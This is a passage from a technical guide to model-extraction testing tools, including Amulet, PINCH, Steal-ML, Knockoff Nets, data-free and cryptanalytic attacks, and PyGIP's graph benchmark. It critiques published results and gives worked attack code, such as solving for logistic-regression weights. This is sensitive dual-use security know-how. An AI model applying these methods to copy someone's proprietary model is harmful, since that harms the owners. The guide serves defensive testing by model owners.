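In the ten-photograph leaf example from the first section, the models agree on nine photographs and are both right on six of those, so correct fidelity is six out of nine, or 67%. Dividing by all ten photographs would give 60%.

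The published results appear to mix these two calculations. In the outlier experiment, one data set is Census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With only two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. The share of inputs on which both are right must therefore be half of the two accuracies' sum minus the disagreement rate. For the undefended victim this is

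$$\tfrac{1}{2}(84.60+84.56-0.88)=84.14,$$

which matches the reported correct fidelity of 84.14% exactly. Under the stated definition, the score should be 84.14 ÷ 99.12, or 84.9%. In a second experiment, on adversarial training, the Census figures do fit the stated definition. The difference is small here, but on CIFAR-10 it is large: the undefended victim's 77.7% would become 89.8%. A reader shouldn't compare correct fidelity between the two experiments without converting one of them.

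#### Adversarial training and extraction

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Waheed and colleagues trained victim models with input alterations of up to 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, then extracted each one. On Fashion-MNIST, fidelity rose from 92.4% with the smallest alterations to 96.2% with the largest. They suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal by producing more predictable decision boundaries.

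This experiment doesn't establish that, because it includes no extraction from an undefended victim. In the outlier experiment, extraction from an undefended Census victim reached 99.1% fidelity, higher than for any of the adversarially trained victims (95.3% to 98.3%). The comparison is rough, since the undefended victims in the two experiments had somewhat different accuracies, but it suggests the opposite.

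The highest fidelity, 99.7%, came from a victim trained on photographs of public figures with the largest alterations. The victim's accuracy had fallen to 66.0%, from 82.9% without the defence. This may be because it gave nearly every photograph the same class, which any surrogate could learn to do. Counting how many inputs the defended victim assigns to each class would show whether this had happened.

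#### Installing Amulet

The command `pip install amuletml` installs *Amulet*, whose package page lists version 0.6.0. In January 2026, DepScope listed version 0.5.0 with an Apache 2.0 licence, so there has been at least one release since. DepScope also counted only five downloads a week, and a library with so few users may have bugs that nobody has reported.

Amulet's default settings are designed for a VGG network (an older type of image classifier) trained on CelebA or CIFAR-10, so testers with other models will probably need to tune the settings. Amulet can't yet combine two defences that act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD. It has an optional add-on for language models, but the published experiments on those models cover poisoning, not extraction.

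### PINCH: one scenario, many machines

Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022), in *PINCH*, looked at how the success of extraction varies with the victim's architecture, its data and the hardware it runs on. Each combination normally takes a good deal of engineering, because attack code often works with only one framework or a few models. PINCH stores each combination as a scenario, a short structured description in the JSON format, which the user can set up from a command line or in a browser. The framework then does the following:

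1. It loads the victim and the data. If no suitable victim exists, it can adapt a pre-trained network to the new data.
2. It creates a software environment for the attack, with older library versions in a separate Python environment or container if necessary.
3. It assigns processors and runs several scenarios at once if there is room. Side-channel attacks run alone, because other programs would disturb their measurements.
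4. It converts the inputs to the format the attack needs, runs the attack, and records the queries, answers and scores.

An owner choosing between two networks for the leaf classifier could write two scenarios that differ only in the architecture. Hackett's team covered 92 victim models across 21 architectures and four data sets.

The three extraction attacks need very different access. Knockoff Nets, with random sampling, needs only the victim's answers. DeepSniffer measures the graphics processor's activity while the victim runs, including how long each operation takes and how much memory it reads and writes, and uses a trained model to work out the sequence of layers. DeepRecon runs a second program on the victim's computer and watches the processor's cache to see which functions of the machine-learning framework the victim calls. DeepSniffer and DeepRecon recover only the architecture,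 so an attacker would still need queries or training data to obtain a working copy. They are a concern when the model shares a machine with other people's programs, but an outsider who can only upload leaf photographs can't use them.

#### Differences between models

With Knockoff Nets, the most successful victim for the attacker was DenseNet-161, a conventional convolutional network.

| Data set | Classes | Queries | Fidelity to DenseNet-161 |
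|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10,000 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 52% |
| ImageNet subset | 1,000 | 80,000 | 29% |

Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG16 were also easier to copy than newer ones such as ConvNeXt Small. Fidelity to ViT-B/16, an image transformer, never exceeded 18% on any of the three data sets. The number of layers within one family made little difference. *ML-Doctor* had reported no clear relation between a victim's complexity and attack success, but all five architectures it tested were older convolutional networks.

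Hackett and colleagues infer that complex architectures can hinder an attacker, but in their tests the surrogate always had the victim's architecture. Transformers are hard to train on small data sets, so the low scores may only show that the surrogate failed to learn. On handwritten digits, fidelity was at most 18%, and guessing gives about 10%. This supports that explanation, at least if the victim itself recognised digits well. A simple convolutional surrogate could probably have learned far more from the same 10,000 answers, and an attacker could use one, since Orekondy's team found that Knockoff Nets works with mismatched architectures.

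DeepSniffer's results depended on both the model and the software running it. Its best score was 0.78, for DenseNet-161 on a GTX 1080 graphics card. It did badly on ConvNeXt, RegNet and the transformer, which contain operations or designs absent from its predictor's training data. It also failed on every model running in TensorFlow, where extra operations made the predictor greatly overestimate the number of layers. VGG16 scored 0.64 in PyTorch and −28.76 in TensorFlow. The paper calls this score fidelity, but it differs from a surrogate's fidelity, which is a share of matching answers and can't be negative.

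DeepRecon was better at recognising a network's family than the exact model. Averaged over four processors, it identified the DenseNet family 84% of the time, but no individual DenseNet more than 52% of the time. The processor mattered even more. Average success at identifying the family was 84% on an Intel i7-6850K and 32% on an older i5-3470, so an owner who tested only on the older machine would underestimate how well the attack works on the newer one.

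#### Attacks on the stolen copy

Hackett and colleagues also ran model inversion on surrogates that Knockoff Nets had produced, as Trail of Bits did in its PrivacyRaven experiment. Digits began to take clear shape after 500 queries. For a classifier of ten celebrities' faces, broad features such as face shape and eye position appeared after about 10,000 queries.

Fidelity on the faces levelled off at about 25,000 queries, but the reconstructed images kept changing. Two surrogates with equal fidelity can therefore reveal different things about the training data, so an owner worried about privacy has to run the reconstruction attack as well as measure fidelity. Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) addresses combined attacks more generally and has public code.

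The PINCH paper does not link to its code, so most testers can use its findings but not the tool itself. Rebuilding the side-channel tests would also require particular processors and library versions, a common difficulty with on-device attacks.

### When one attack is enough

Using the same attack on every victim makes the results comparable, but a low score may be due to a weak attack rather than a victim that is hard to extract. Each of these frameworks includes only one of the many published methods for training a surrogate, and a victim that resists that method might not resist the others.

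A control run can help distinguish a resistant victim from a failed attack. The tester trains the surrogate's architecture on the same images, using their true labels instead of the victim's answers. If accuracy is also poor in this run, the problem is the surrogate or its training, and low fidelity is weak evidence that the victim is resistant. This would have been a useful check on PINCH's transformer result.

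One attack can be enough to show an owner considering a defence that it has a harmful side effect. DP-SGD's ten-point increase in fidelity on CelebA is a warning whatever other attacks might do. If the first attack finds no side effect, the evidence is weaker, and a second attack with different queries or less detailed answers is worth running. Amulet is the most practical of the three for the first test because it is installable and has an open licence. ART's Knockoff Nets could provide the second, with the same victims before and after the defence, the same query budget and several random seeds.

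## Code released with single papers

ART can recover the weights of a network with one hidden layer, but it has no attack that solves for the parameters of a logistic regression, trains a surrogate entirely on generated images or recovers a deeper network. To run these attacks, a tester often has to start from the code that researchers published with their paper.

Code released with a paper can also show what the published result depended on. MET's versions of ActiveThief and Knockoff Nets scored several points below the original papers. Details that might explain such gaps, like the starting weights or number of epochs, are often only in the authors' scripts. However, researchers usually move on to other work after publication, and their code may run only with library versions from that year.

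### Solving for the weights of simple models

Steal-ML, the code from Tramèr's team, includes the equation-solving attack from the first section. Suppose a logistic regression predicts whether a leaf is diseased from two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns the probability $p$. Each query gives one linear equation for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\beta$, so three queries are enough to find the two weights and the offset.

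| Query $(x_1,x_2)$ | Returned $p$ | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta=0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1+\beta=2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2+\beta=-0.5$ |

The weights are therefore 2 and −1, and the offset is 0.5. A fourth query at (1, 1) can check this, because the copy predicts log-odds of 1.5 there, or a probability of 0.8176. If the service returns something else, it is probably not a plain logistic regression, or it transforms the measurements first.

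The three queries must be independent, which here means they do not lie on one line. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal the offset and the sum of the weights, but not the individual weights.

Given the queries `X` and the returned probabilities `p`, the whole attack takes two lines of Python:

```python
A = np.column_stack([X, np.ones(len(X))])
w1, w2, beta = np.linalg.solve(A, np.log(p / (1 - p)))
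```

Rounding makes the copy less exact. If the service rounds its outputs to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same calculation gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and an offset of 0.49. Rounding causes larger errors for queries far from the decision boundary. At (5, 0), the true probability of 0.99997 rounds to 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted several two-class models with this method, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the victims on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the victims' by less than a billionth. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

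With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear. A model with $c$ classes and $d$ features has $c(d+1)$ unknowns, which for ten digits and 64 pixels is 650, the number of queries in the Amazon attack. The code starts from a guess and adjusts the parameters until the copy's probabilities match the victim's. For multiclass logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights, this search has a single best solution. Small neural networks have no such guarantee, and the search can settle on parameters that fit imperfectly. These are the results for a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters:

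| Queries | Fidelity on test data | Fidelity on uniform random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Decision trees need another method because their confidence values do not change smoothly with the input. Every input that ends on the same branch gets the same value, so a precise value such as 0.8713 can identify the branch. The attack changes one feature at a time. A new value shows that the input has crossed into another branch, and a binary search then finds the threshold. On BigML, this took 1,150 queries for a credit-risk tree and 4,013 for one trained on a steak survey, and both copies matched the victim trees on all tested inputs.

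Getting Steal-ML to run takes some work. According to the README from Tramèr and colleagues, some experiments need an active Amazon or BigML account, and each project folder has its own requirements. The neural-network experiments used the library Theano, whose original developers ended major development in 2017. The undated *Steal-ML* page on awesome.facts.dev lists the last change as almost four years earlier. The README names no licence. Public code without one generally remains under its authors' full copyright, so a company should look for a licence file or ask them before reusing it.

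Most testers can avoid Steal-ML's old code. The two lines above are enough for a two-class logistic regression, and the security company Dreadnode lists an `equation_solving` attack in its toolkit's documentation. Steal-ML is still useful for repeating the 2016 experiments and for its decision-tree attack.

### The original Knockoff Nets repository

ART includes the Knockoff Nets algorithm but leaves most of the training settings to the user. The original repository splits the attack into two scripts. `transfer.py` sends images to the victim and saves them with its answers. `train.py` trains a surrogate on the saved answers and can do so for several query budgets in one run. This split makes it easy to train several surrogates on one set of answers. Doing the same in ART requires wrapping a stored table of answers as the victim.

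| Setting | Original experiments | ART default |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | 60,000 in the main results | 1 |
| Victim's answers | Probabilities for every class | Hard labels |
| Surrogate | ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet | Supplied by the user |
| Epochs | 100 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, divided by ten every 60 epochs | Set by the user's optimiser |

The number of epochs comes from the paper's supplement and differs from the 200 used in the README's example command.

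Orekondy and colleagues found that, for a victim with 256 object classes, surrogates trained on hard labels reached only 76 to 84% of the accuracy they had with full probabilities. Keeping the two highest scores raised this to 91%, and keeping the five highest raised it to 96%. Rounding all the scores to two decimal places lowered accuracy by only about 1%. A tester who leaves ART on its default will therefore probably get a weaker attack than the paper's, at least for a victim with many classes.

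The repository also includes downloadable trained victims and surrogates, so testers can check their installation before attacking anything new. In the README, Orekondy and colleagues warn of minor differences from the paper because they substantially rewrote the code before release. The surrogates below all used 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

| Victim's task | Surrogate accuracy, paper | Surrogate accuracy, repository |
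|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| 200 bird species | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 47.7% | 43.6% |

The gap for eye disease is more than "minor", but that test set has only 1,000 images, so chance could account for much of it. Someone who gets 61% on the bird classifier, though, has good reason to suspect a faulty installation.

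The README leaves the accuracies of the adaptive surrogates blank. Its example commands for random and adaptive sampling also write to the same folder, so running both as printed may overwrite the first set of answers. It makes sense to check that the adaptive version runs before relying on it. In the paper, with queries from ImageNet, adaptive sampling raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points on three of the four victims and lowered it by 3.1 points on the eye disease victim.

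The code has an LGPL 3.0 licence, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. Its last recorded update was in December 2022, and its stated requirements are Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.1, both long out of date. The saved answers are pickle files, which can contain hidden code just as saved PyTorch models can, so they are safer to open in a container or on a separate machine.

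### Extraction without any real images

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) starts with a generator that has not been trained on any images. By contrast, Knockoff Nets needs a large collection of photographs, and Black-Box Ripper needs real images to train its generator.

The attack is a game between the generator and the surrogate. For a generated image $x$, the two models' disagreement is the sum of the differences between their outputs:

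$$L(x)=\sum_k |v_k(x)-s_k(x)|.$$

The surrogate learns to minimise $L$ while the generator learns to maximise it, which steers the queries toward images that the surrogate still copies badly. Once the surrogate has learned to copy those, the generator has to find others. The images need not be recognisable to a person.

Training the surrogate is straightforward, because the attacker can calculate its gradients. Training the generator is harder. The attacker needs to know how $L$ changes with each pixel, and part of that change happens inside the victim. The attack estimates it with forward differences. It shifts the image by a small amount $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, queries the victim again and compares the results:

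$$\nabla_x L\approx d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u.$$

Here $u$ has length 1 and $d$ is the number of pixel values. If a shift of 0.01 raises the disagreement from 0.400 to 0.406, the slope in that direction is 0.6, and the generator should move its images that way. A single direction gives little information about an image with 3,072 pixel values, but the errors tend to cancel over many images.

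This estimate would not work with hard labels. A tiny shift in the input almost never changes the victim's predicted class, so the output would look constant and the attacker would learn nothing about its slope.

The estimates also use up queries. If each round has one generator update and five surrogate updates, with 256 images per update, the generator uses 512 queries (two per image) and the surrogate uses 1,280. At 1,792 queries per round, 20 million queries are enough for about 11,000 rounds.

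Truong's team trained a surrogate that reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on photographs of house numbers with 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) describes a similar game between a generator and a surrogate, also with estimated gradients, and used up to 30 million queries. Orekondy's team put the price of commercial image services at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000, compared with $60 to $120 for the 60,000 in the Knockoff Nets experiments. An attacker who can download a few thousand ordinary photographs would have little reason to pay the difference.

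Truong and colleagues consider their attack a bigger threat when the model runs on the attacker's own phone or computer, because queries there are free and usually unlimited. Their project page links to public code. A tester should start with their example and log every call to the victim, including the extra ones for gradient estimates, because counting only training images would understate the query budget.

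### Recovering deeper networks

Data-free extraction produces only an approximate copy. To recover actual weights, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the two-layer attack to deeper ReLU networks and published their code with the paper, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

Extra layers make it harder to tell which neuron caused a kink. Take two first-layer neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x_1)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x_2)$, and a second-layer neuron that switches on when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1. The neuron $h_1$ switches along the straight line $x_1=0$, so an attacker who measures its weights at several points on that line always gets the same ratio. The second-layer neuron switches along a bent line:

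- where both inputs are positive, along $x_1+x_2=1$
- where $x_2$ is negative, along $x_1=1$
- where $x_1$ is negative, along $x_2=1$

Measurements at different points on it therefore disagree. The attack collects many kinks and looks for measurements that repeat, which identify the first-layer neurons.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input, treat that output as the input to a network with one layer fewer, and repeat the process. However, they cannot choose the hidden values freely, because ReLU never gives a negative number. At any one point some neurons are also off, so the attack cannot measure the weights applied to their outputs there. It has to combine partial measurements from several kinks to recover all the weights of a deeper neuron.

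The signs were the main obstacle. For some layers, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of neuron signs. This is feasible with 20 neurons, which have about a million combinations, but not with 256.

The attacker must also know the architecture, be able to send any real numbers as inputs, and receive the complete raw output at 64-bit precision. Under these conditions, Carlini's team recovered a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output was never off by more than $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. The largest of their deeper networks had only about 4,000 parameters and took roughly 370,000 queries.

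*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2024) later introduced a way to recover the signs without trying every combination. This took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster et al., 2024) showed that recovering the weights, rather than the signs, was now the bottleneck. Its faster version of the attack still took 98 minutes on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters.

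In a 2025 paper, Carlini, Shamir and others extracted nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, using only hard labels instead of the raw outputs that earlier attacks needed. Withholding scores therefore does not rule out weight recovery in principle. However, these demonstrations used plain fully connected networks, and the attacker still needs very fine control over the inputs. A leaf classifier that accepts only ordinary photographs, with whole-number pixel values, allows much less of that control.

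### How much research code still runs

Each of these repositories might fail on a current computer. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. They studied attacks and defences for models that run on phones and other devices, including query attacks designed for cloud services. They looked for code in each paper and on the website Papers With Code, and wrote to the authors if the paper was new. Two graduate students in cybersecurity then had up to a week to make each faulty project produce its published results.

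| Projects | Listed | With code | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on app files or device memory | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks through side channels or hardware | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks through queries | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| All attacks | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| All defences | 25 | 18 | 16 |

The team found no code for 15 of the 25 attacks, while the code failed for only two of the other ten. The defences did better partly because companies or industry groups maintain six of them. A few more attacks may have code, since the team did not write to the researchers who published older papers.

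The two failed attacks were ActiveThief and DeepRecon. Hackett's team had run DeepRecon for PINCH two years earlier, so the code may still be usable even though it could not be made to work within one week. In the failed projects, Nayan's team often found missing core modules, dead links to models or data, old package versions and hardware requirements that they could no longer meet. Projects more than five years old were the hardest to reproduce, and Steal-ML, the original Knockoff Nets code and the 2020 cryptanalytic code are all now older than that.

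Reproducing a paper's results was also easier than attacking a new model. The team collected about 210,000 Android apps containing 3,000 distinct models. Only eight were in the PyTorch format that ML-Doctor's code requires, and none of them loaded. The code did work on the paper's own models, where the attack reached 92 to 94% accuracy. The team also reproduced DeepSniffer's published results, but the tool failed on the real models because their log files were incompatible.

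These failures are weak evidence of how secure the apps' models are. An attacker who wanted one particular model could convert it to another format or rewrite the loading code, which were not tried in the study's broad survey. Nayan's team also doubt that query attacks are practical on small devices, since even 10,000 queries noticeably increase power use and might alert a defender. This matters less if the attacker owns the device.

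Nayan's team published their own materials. The accompanying *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* recommends a separate software environment for each project, with the Python version given in that project's README. It also provides a script that runs each project for 20 seconds. This shows that a program starts, but a tester still needs to reproduce at least one published score before trusting the program's result on a new victim.

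## PyGIP and GraphIP-Bench: extraction of graph neural networks

The victims in the earlier sections classify each input on its own. A graph neural network (GNN) works on a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between them, and uses the links in its predictions. Suppose each node is a field, its features are measurements of the leaves there, and edges join adjacent fields. To predict whether a field has rust, a GNN combines the field's features with those of its neighbours. In a simple version, one layer computes

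$$h_i=\max\Big(0,\;W\cdot\frac{1}{|N(i)|+1}\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}x_j\Big),$$

where $x_j$ holds the features of node $j$, $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $W$ contains the learned weights.

With a single feature and a weight of 1, a field that scores 0.2 and has two neighbours at 0.8 gets an average of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the model predicts rust. Without the two edges, the field's score would stay at 0.2 and the model would predict healthy. A second layer adds the neighbours' neighbours. In a network where nodes have about 37 edges each, one prediction can depend on more than a thousand other nodes.

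A query to a GNN therefore needs edges as well as features. ART's `predict` method takes an array with one row per input, which has no obvious place for edges. The query budget is also less informative than it is for images, because two attackers with the same budget can know very different amounts about the graph.

PyGIP is a Python library of extraction attacks and defences for graph neural networks. In May 2026 its developers published *GraphIP-Bench*, a benchmark that runs twelve attacks and twelve defences under fixed conditions, and added the code to the library.

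### Setting up an attack

The user creates a dataset object and passes it to an attack or a defence. This example follows the class definitions in PyGIP's reference pages:

```python
from pygip.datasets import Cora
from pygip.models.attack import ModelExtractionAttack0
from pygip.models.defense import RandomWM

dataset = Cora(api_type="dgl")                       # graph, features and labels
attack = ModelExtractionAttack0(dataset, 1.0, 1.0)   # all real features and edges
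results = attack.attack()

defence = RandomWM(dataset, 0.25)
defence.defend()
```

Cora is a network of 2,708 scientific papers with citations as edges, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. The code does not define a victim model because the attack object trains one itself. The attack object can also load a saved model through the optional `model_path` argument. `RandomWM` is a watermarking defence.

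PyGIP's documentation is inconsistent. The quick-start example on its package page creates the attack with `ModelExtractionAttack0(dataset, 0.25)`, where 0.25 is a sampling ratio. The class in the reference pages requires two ratios, one for features and one for edges, so this call would raise an error. An older-looking PyGIP page shows the same class with a node fraction instead of the two ratios. The *Implementation* guide calls `pyg` (PyTorch Geometric) the default graph format, but its code sample sets `dgl` (Deep Graph Library), the only format that most of the built-in attacks list as supported. Calling Python's `help()` on the installed class shows which arguments it takes.

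The CEGA attack trains for 10 epochs by default, while the benchmark used 200. A victim trained for 10 epochs may have learned very little, and fidelity would then be measured against a model that nobody would deploy.

### Twelve attacks from five papers

| Attack | Where its queries come from |
|---|---|
| MEA0 | Random nodes of the real graph |
| MEA1 | Nodes chosen by their number of edges |
| MEA2 | An artificial graph with random features |
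| MEA3, MEA5 | Chosen nodes together with their neighbours |
| MEA4 | Random nodes, then others with similar features |
| AdvMEA | Artificial graphs with features typical of each class |
| CEGA | Real nodes chosen over several rounds |
| Realistic | Real nodes, with a second model guessing missing edges |
| DFEA_I, DFEA_II, DFEA_III | Generated graphs |

The six MEA attacks are variants from one 2022 study, and the three DFEA attacks are variants of one data-free method, so PyGIP's documentation lists five attack modules, each with one source paper. Any average over the twelve attacks gives half its weight to the MEA study. DFEA_I trains the surrogate on the victim's scores, DFEA_II uses only hard labels, and DFEA_III trains two surrogates on hard labels while pushing them to agree.

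The benchmark classifies nine attacks as using real data and three as data-free, but PyGIP's reference pages describe MEA2 as data-free too. According to those pages, DFEA_I uses the victim's gradients, which an outsider would not have, but the benchmark's version works without them.

*CEGA* (2025) comes from the same research group as the benchmark. Like ActiveThief, the attack uses its surrogate to choose the next queries, but the choice also depends on how central a node is in the graph, since a well-connected node influences many predictions.

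Unusually, the Realistic attack's query function replaces the victim's labels with wrong ones at a default rate of 15%. This may simulate an unreliable service, but an owner who wants a worst-case test should set the rate to zero.

### Budgets and access to the graph

*GraphIP-Bench* uses five query budgets of 0.05×, 0.10×, 0.25×, 0.50× and 1.00× the size of the test set. The number of queries therefore varies by graph. Cora's standard test set has 1,000 papers, so its budgets run from 50 to 1,000 queries.

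The benchmark also varies what the attacker can see of the real graph. The attacker gets features and edges, features only, edges only, or neither. These are mean fidelities over seven of the graphs and all five budgets:

| Attack | Features and edges | Features only | Edges only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 83.8% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 19.6% |
| MEA2 | 74.7% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| AdvMEA | 63.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
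| CEGA | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| DFEA_III | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

MEA0 performs as well with half of the real data as with all of it, but its performance collapses without any. MEA2 and DFEA_III generate their own graphs, so their scores stay the same regardless of how much real data is available. *GraphIP-Bench* also names AdvMEA, CEGA and Realistic as options for an attacker with no access to the real graph.

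PyGIP's source code for AdvMEA contradicts this. The attack has no setting to limit how much real data it uses. It always starts from a real piece of the graph with 45 to 50 nodes, then reads the features and true labels of every node in the graph to work out what each class typically looks like. If the benchmark ran this code, AdvMEA's 64.4% in the last column is not a data-free result.

The code also ignores the query budget. For each class, it builds ten artificial graphs, each as large as the real piece, and queries the victim for a label on every node. On Cora, which has seven classes, this takes between 3,195 and 3,550 labels including the real piece, more than three times the largest official budget. AdvMEA's fidelity on Cora stays between 67.4% and 69.0% at all five budgets, which is consistent with the setting having no effect.

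### Fidelity on Cora and Computers

The full design covers ten graphs and repeats every combination with three random seeds, for 7,200 attack runs in total. The default victim is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, with a hidden layer of 16 units.

On Cora, with real features and edges and the largest budget, eleven of the twelve attacks reached between 88.5% and 96.8% fidelity, and the other, AdvMEA, reached 68.2%. Results varied much more on Computers, a network of 13,752 products linked when customers buy them together. The table gives mean fidelity and standard deviation, in percent.

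| Attack | 0.05× | 0.25× | 1.00× |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 51.0 ± 7.0 | 67.0 ± 1.5 | 80.5 ± 4.6 |
| MEA4 | 38.4 ± 13.4 | 63.6 ± 4.0 | 83.7 ± 4.3 |
| AdvMEA | 35.5 ± 17.8 | 26.9 ± 22.4 | 22.8 ± 11.8 |
| CEGA | 36.0 ± 25.0 | 43.4 ± 17.5 | 54.1 ± 33.4 |
| Realistic | 64.5 ± 33.7 | 67.7 ± 45.3 | 67.0 ± 44.8 |
| DFEA_I | 67.5 ± 12.4 | 60.3 ± 25.5 | 55.8 ± 28.2 |
| DFEA_II | 43.9 ± 8.1 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 28.4 ± 20.5 |
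| DFEA_III | 72.9 ± 5.5 | 72.9 ± 3.1 | 82.1 ± 2.8 |

MEA0 and MEA4 improve substantially with more queries, and most of MEA4's gain comes after the smallest budgets. AdvMEA and DFEA_I appear to get worse, but the declines may be due to chance, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations are large. The gap between MEA0 and MEA4 at the largest budget is also too small to rank them.

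GraphIP-Bench concludes that fidelity levels off at medium budgets. This is roughly true on Cora, but on Computers MEA0 gained another 13.5 points between 0.25× and 1.00×. An owner who tested only at the medium budget would underestimate the attack.

#### Surrogates that give one answer

Some of the Computers scores need a baseline. When MEA1 has no real data, it scores 56.1% accuracy and 40.4% fidelity at every budget. Its macro F1 is only 7.2%. F1 combines the share of a class's nodes that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right, and macro F1 averages this over all classes. Suppose a surrogate gives every node the same class, and a share $p$ of the nodes really belong to it. Its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$ for that class and zero for the other nine, so macro F1 is

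$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}=\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{2\times0.561}{1.561}=7.2\%.$$

The match is exact, so this surrogate almost certainly makes the same prediction for every input. A surrogate can therefore reach about 40% fidelity on Computers without really copying the victim. AdvMEA's fidelity is below that level at four of the five budgets.

On Computers, DFEA_II has identical scores at the four larger budgets: 28.4% fidelity, 30.1% accuracy and 4.3% macro F1. The same formula with $p=0.301$ gives a macro F1 of 4.6%, which suggests that these runs also produced models that predict one class for every node. An appendix to *GraphIP-Bench* examines the repeated entries. DFEA_II was the best attack on Cora at the largest budget, with 96.8%, so its low scores on Computers are a failure of the attack on that graph.

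#### Weak victims

The Realistic attack has the opposite problem on Computers, with fidelity of about 67% and accuracy of about 1%. As the first section explained, fidelity cannot exceed 100% minus the gap between the two models' accuracies, so the victims in these runs must have had an average accuracy of 34% or less. The large standard deviation would fit two runs with almost perfect fidelity and one with about 4%, in which case the attack twice copied a victim that was nearly always wrong.

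Other victims on this graph were weak too. In the defence experiments, one version of the Computers model returned only its top class. This restriction doesn't change the model's predictions, and 34.8% of them were correct. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 56.1%, at least on the test set from the extraction runs. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) cites 90.3% accuracy for a GNN on a Computers data set. The benchmark's figures for this graph are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could copy a well-trained model.

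Accuracy was also low on OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers in 40 classes, where undefended victims reached 37.7% to 54.9%. The team attribute this to the difficulty of the task, but a hidden layer of 16 units is also small for 40 classes. A larger victim would probably be more accurate, and it might be easier or harder to copy.

#### Graphs whose neighbours differ

In eight of the ten graphs, most edges join nodes of the same class. The share of edges that do so, called edge homophily, is 0.81 on Cora. The exceptions are RomanEmpire, at 0.29, and AmazonRatings, at 0.45. *GraphIP-Bench* describes such graphs as "systematically harder to steal".

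Two graphs are weak evidence for that, and their results differ. At the 0.25× budget, the strongest attacks that use real data reached 77% fidelity on RomanEmpire but at least 93% on AmazonRatings. On Computers, where homophily is 0.78, no attack exceeded 73% at that budget. Homophily may matter, but these graphs also differ in number of classes and victim quality.

### Simple attacks and small budgets

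Choosing queries carefully helped no more here than in MET's image experiments. On the seven more homophilic graphs in the original protocol, MEA0, which picks nodes at random, averaged 83.8% fidelity, and the best attack that queries real nodes averaged 83.9%. CEGA was ahead on some graphs when queries were scarce. On Cora at 0.10×, or 100 queries, it reached 86.5%, compared with 82.6% for MEA0.

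Running times differ far more than fidelity. These are total times in minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, with the largest budget:

| Attack | Cora | Computers | CoauthorPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 0.69 | 2.18 | 1.36 |
| CEGA | 1.07 | 3.51 | 2.15 |
| AdvMEA | 2.35 | 13.0 | 4.93 |
| DFEA_III | 1.48 | 3.30 | 1.52 |
| Realistic | 90.3 | 840 | 976 |

Testers have little reason to start with the Realistic attack. On Cora, it took about 130 times as long as MEA0 and reached a lower fidelity (88.5% against 92.4%). On CoauthorPhysics, a network of 34,493 researchers, it took over 16 hours because it trains a second model to predict edges.

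The twelve attacks do not include every strong method for small budgets. Podhajski and colleagues found a way to do most of the work before sending any queries:

1. Build an encoder, the part of a GNN that turns each node into a list of numbers.
2. Use these numbers to sort the available nodes into as many clusters as there are queries.
3. Query one node from each cluster.
4. Train a small network to predict the victim's labels from the encoder's output.

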